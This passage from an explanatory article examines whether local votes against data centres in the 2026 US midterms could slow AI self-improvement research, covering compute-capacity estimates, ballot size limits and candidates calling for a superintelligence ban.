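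Some people see the votes as a judgement on AI itself. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for people's fear of losing their jobs to AI, as well as rising energy prices. CBS News found that voters who thought AI does more harm than good opposed data centres in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. But disliking AI is very different from wanting the government to stop research, and could equally lead someone to want protection for jobs or children.

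The industry has responded as if the problem were local. After the election, the trade group Infrastructure for America announced a voluntary pledge to be more open, invest in communities and avoid straining their power and water supplies, WOWO reports.

The votes could still slow self-improvement, because it needs computing power. Texas is due to provide about a quarter of the new data centre capacity expected in the United States by 2030, according to an estimate in Free Press Journal. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on construction. If American capacity would otherwise double every year, and a moratorium removed a quarter of it without any project moving elsewhere, reaching any given level of capacity would take about five months longer.

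Five months is probably too high an estimate, since developers could build in other states. They might also build abroad, but The Conversation reports that Trump has threatened to penalise American companies that do. If he carried out that threat while more states imposed limits, he would unintentionally help restrict the supply of computing power.

A shortage might not affect research first, though. Existing data centres would keep running, and a company could serve fewer customers to keep its chips working on the next model. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, it moved chips between projects within a week. A shortage would slow self-improvement only if it were so severe that companies couldn't protect their research by raising prices or cutting services.

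The size limits in the ballot measures are also far too high to restrict dangerous AI research, even if they protect a town's electricity supply. Conserve Ohio, the group behind several of the measures, wants Ohio voters to decide in 2027 on a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts. A 25-megawatt site can run more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 of these chips could finish a training run of 10^24 operations, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow, in about three days.

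The effect on who holds office may matter more. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after a campaign built around opposing local data centres, and he also called for a pause on AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said the day after the election that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should top the Democrats' agenda. Sanders had told candidates in September that they had "got to start talking about it now", according to Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026).

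Anger over data centres can thus help elect members of Congress who want to stop much more than construction. They will still have to win over colleagues whose voters asked mainly for lower bills, and Lau and colleagues think it is unclear how Congress will handle AI.
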